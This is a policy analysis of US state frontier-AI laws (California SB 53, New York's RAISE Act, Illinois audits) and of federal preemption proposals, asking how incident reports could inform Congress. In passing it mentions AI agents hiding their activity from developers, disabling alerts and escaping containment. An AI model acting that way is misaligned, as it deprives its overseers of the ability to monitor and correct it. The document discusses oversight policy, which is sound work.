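Cal OES is mainly a disaster agency, and its *Reports to the Legislature* lists recent reports on earthquake warnings, firefighting, 911 service and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity work is useful preparation, because many of the incidents that became public in 2026 were computer intrusions. But knowing how a hacker gets into a school's network is only partly helpful for understanding why an AI agent hid its activity from its developer.

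Cal OES has been slow to finish its reviews of past emergencies. According to a California Legislature analysis of AB 2475, a bill on reviews of disaster responses, 23 of the agency's after-action reports were still in progress, some dating back to 2017. Reviewing a wildfire takes much more work than reading a short incident form, so the same delays may not occur. If they did, Congress could receive findings about models that had been out of use for years.

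Funding is also less secure in California because SB 53, unlike the New York and Illinois laws, charges developers no fee. Money for AI specialists at Cal OES has to compete with everything else in the state budget. If a state with fees hired ten specialists at $300,000 a year each, including overhead, and split the $3 million equally among six developers, each would pay $500,000 a year, or 0.1% of the revenue of a company that barely counts as large. Recruiting is probably the harder problem, because the developers want to hire the same people.

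Arnold and Llerena doubt that states will have the resources, expertise or political legitimacy to handle national security matters, and expect the federal government to take the lead when such concerns arise. That seems right for the most serious cases, but a state office can be useful without matching CAISI if it can recognize the few reports that a specialist should see that day and knows whom to call. Singer and colleagues list how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

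Illinois's audits avoid much of this problem because the findings don't have to pass through an official. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the audit methods. From 2028, a congressional aide could read the published material online. Its value will depend on the redactions, and Illinois officials may be no better able to judge them, since the developer only has to give the state a redacted version too.

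### When a federal rule replaces a state report

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept an equivalent federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rule, so California could give a voluntary federal standard some legal force. A developer that chooses the federal route must declare its choice to Cal OES, and it violates California law if it then fails to meet the federal standard. The reporting process that the White House's AI task force ordered in October might qualify if federal officials write down a definition of an incident at least as broad as California's.

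But the switch would also affect California's figures. Developers on the federal route would no longer have to report incidents to Cal OES, which can only summarize what it has reviewed. If four of eight developers switched, California's count might fall by half without any change in how often incidents occurred, much as chemical releases seemed to disappear when plants fell below the reporting threshold. New York avoids this problem because it will get copies of the federal reports, but Illinois doesn't require copies.

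None of this disadvantages Congress if federal agencies share what they receive, but if they don't, New York's copies may be the only ones outside the executive branch.

### What Washington has done about state AI laws

The federal government has spent more effort on stopping state AI laws than on learning from them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, which would have displaced state rules without adding federal ones. Bullock recounts that supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to broadband funding before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Republicans tried again that November with the annual defense bill, but no moratorium became law.

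President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. According to CSIS, it created an AI litigation task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. GovTech reported that states could lose broadband money that Congress had already approved. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act that month anyway.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and it does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. These laws may be hard to challenge. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and MultiState thinks New York's focus on models developed or operated in the state may help its law withstand legal challenges. A suit could still come, since two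 of the laws haven't taken effect. To defend its law, a state would probably have to tell the court what the law had achieved, which might put more on the public record than an annual summary does.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations for a light-touch national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. A month later Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, which reportedly could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS says the model prompted the administration to consider, for the first time, a government review of the most capable models before release. The order that followed in June made the review voluntary, with participating companies giving the government early access to their models. On June 12 the government also barred non-U.S. citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

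The administration therefore changed course because of one model's abilities, and state reports played no part. Early testing gives federal officials better information about a model's abilities than any state has. It gives them much less information about how a company behaves, such as whether its staff respond when an agent disables an alert. Incident reports could provide that information if they reached the same officials.

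Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. A year earlier, Bullock had calculated that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass preemption through the ordinary process. Democrats will choose the bills and chair the committees, but to enact a law they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The change of chairs may matter more for evidence than for legislation, because committees can subpoena documents. Members who got little from OpenAI by asking in 2026 may get more in 2027.

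### Federal bills and the state laws

The Great American AI Act, the House draft from Obernolte and Trahan, is the federal proposal closest to the state laws. It would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also stop states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Like the state laws, it leaves out most companies that merely use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

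The federal draft goes further on audits than any state. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Illinois will require one audit a year.

Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal programs into law. It would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It could encourage developers to disclose break-ins by their models, although Congress wrote it with human hackers in mind.

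Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan is a House Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a much tougher proposal that Senate negotiators have discussed. The September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. No state has the power to block unsafe models today. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature observes that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the statute does not require them to do so. To justify each decision, an agency with the power to block models would need the kind of evidence states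 are collecting.

A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), had appeared by July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as possibly the first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

### Copying the words and using the results

Similar wording in a federal bill doesn't show that its drafters learned how the state law worked. The same is true of state bills. New York's leaders settled on much of the text of California's SB 53 in December 2025, before it had taken effect, so the law's results can't have influenced them.

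California's legislature relied on expert advice. The findings at the start of SB 53 cite the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, testimony at hearings and the voluntary practices of the leading developers. This is respectable evidence about whether a disclosure law is a good idea, but it was gathered before anyone had tried one.

Members of Congress had little more to go on in 2026. SB 53 had made public only safety frameworks and transparency reports. A bill could cite those, but they are better evidence of what companies promise than of what happens. The closest thing to an official assessment of the law's first year is the set of recommendations that California published in November, five months after the House draft. The state produced them because Newsom ordered them after a scandal.

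From 2027, it will be fairly simple to tell whether federal drafters are copying the states or learning, by looking at what they change. All three states use a definition of a critical safety incident that seems not to have covered the Hugging Face attack. Repeating that definition word for word in the next federal draft would be copying, while extending it to escapes that injure nobody would show that drafters had learned something from the events of 2026. Even then, the credit would belong mostly to journalists, independent investigators and the companies that came forward, not to state reports.

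### Ending the trial early

Suppose Congress passed a three-year freeze on July 1, 2027. By then California would have published one summary, covering 2026, and New York and Illinois would have collected six months of incident reports. The freeze would last until July 2030, and Congress would lose most of the results due during that time: New York's first three summaries, and Illinois's first two summaries and first audits.

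The states couldn't make up the loss later. SB 53 says it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so California would have no argument for continuing. Its agency could still summarize the reports it already had, but a three-year gap would make it very difficult to compare 2027 with 2030. By then the models would have changed completely and the specialists would have found other jobs.

Supporters of a federal law can reply with good reason that a national reporting duty would produce better data than three states can. Reports would go to people with access to classified intelligence and CAISI's test results, without a state official having to decide whether to forward them. The House draft would also produce more audits. Auditing four developers twice a year for three years would produce 24, while the Illinois law would produce at most 12 for the same companies by July 2030.

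Whether the reply holds depends on the terms of the federal law. A federal reporting duty that used the states' definition would miss the same incidents. If the receiving agency kept the reports to itself, Congress might see less than it could under the state laws. The EPA's attempt in 2006 to let more factories file a shorter form shows that a federal agency can also lose interest in its own data. Congress could guard against this by requiring the agency to report to named committees every year and to send the states copies. If it did both, losing the state reports would matter much less, though the chance to compare two definitions would still be gone.

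### Designing preemption

Several proposals are meant to set national rules while preserving some opportunity to learn from the states. They differ in which state laws they would displace and for how long.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Duration | What the federal government would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| House draft | Laws targeting the development of AI models | Three years | Disclosures about catastrophic risk, and audits twice a year |
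| Dean Ball | Laws aimed at AI developers on disclosure, pricing, discrimination and mental health | Three years, with permanent federal duties | Public accounts of safety practices and of how models should behave |
| Frazier | Laws on how companies develop and distribute models, unless a state gets a waiver | Three years | A national collection of results from state experiments |
| Bullock | Only the kinds of law that federal rules replace | No fixed period | Depends on the rules Congress adopts at each stage |

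Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, set out his plan in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* in the fall of 2025. The ban on state laws would expire automatically after three years, which he calls a "learning period", but the federal transparency duties would stay. He later advised on the Carnegie guide to SB 53 and then joined OpenAI, which would have to comply with those duties.

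Ball's plan would also fix a weakness in the state laws, which use a company's revenue to decide whether it must explain its safety practices. His plan uses spending on AI research instead. His example is Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and intends to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligent system. Without a product, it may never reach $500 million in revenue, so under SB 53 it could train an extremely powerful model without publishing a safety framework. It also wouldn't owe a transparency report until it released a model.

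However, the learning period would produce less evidence than its name suggests. The federal duties Ball proposes cover what developers publish about their plans and their models' intended behavior, but his outline doesn't include incident reporting. Since his ban covers state disclosure mandates, states couldn't pass new laws requiring incident reports until the three years were over.

Frazier's draft bill puts more weight on experiments. A state could ask for a waiver to try an innovative policy on AI development if it met strict criteria, including limits on the effect in other states. But every waiver would end with the three-year freeze. A state that received one after eighteen months would have only eighteen months left to pass a law, set up an office and collect results, which might allow for only one annual audit.

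Bullock's narrower approach does not depend on dates. He cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left them free to make rules about damaged luggage and zoning around airports. Applied to frontier AI, this approach would let Congress take over regulation of safety frameworks first, since it already has several dozen pages from each company to study. States would keep incident reporting until their summaries and audits have come in.

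Congress would need to write that choice into the statute. Bullock explains that when federal regulation of a subject is comprehensive enough, courts may conclude that it leaves no room for state law, even if Congress never said so. Courts reached that conclusion about the construction and operation of nuclear power plants. A broad federal frontier law that didn't mention state reporting could therefore end that reporting by accident.

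One part of Frazier's plan would be worth having under any of these designs, or with no preemption. He wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to run a clearinghouse that collects the results of state AI policies, compares them and recommends what to copy. The clearinghouse would also give California officials an obvious place to send a worrying incident report. Frazier would make some federal funding or technical help depend on states setting measurable goals and collecting data, so that their laws are more informative. The December 2025 order instead uses federal money to discourage state laws.
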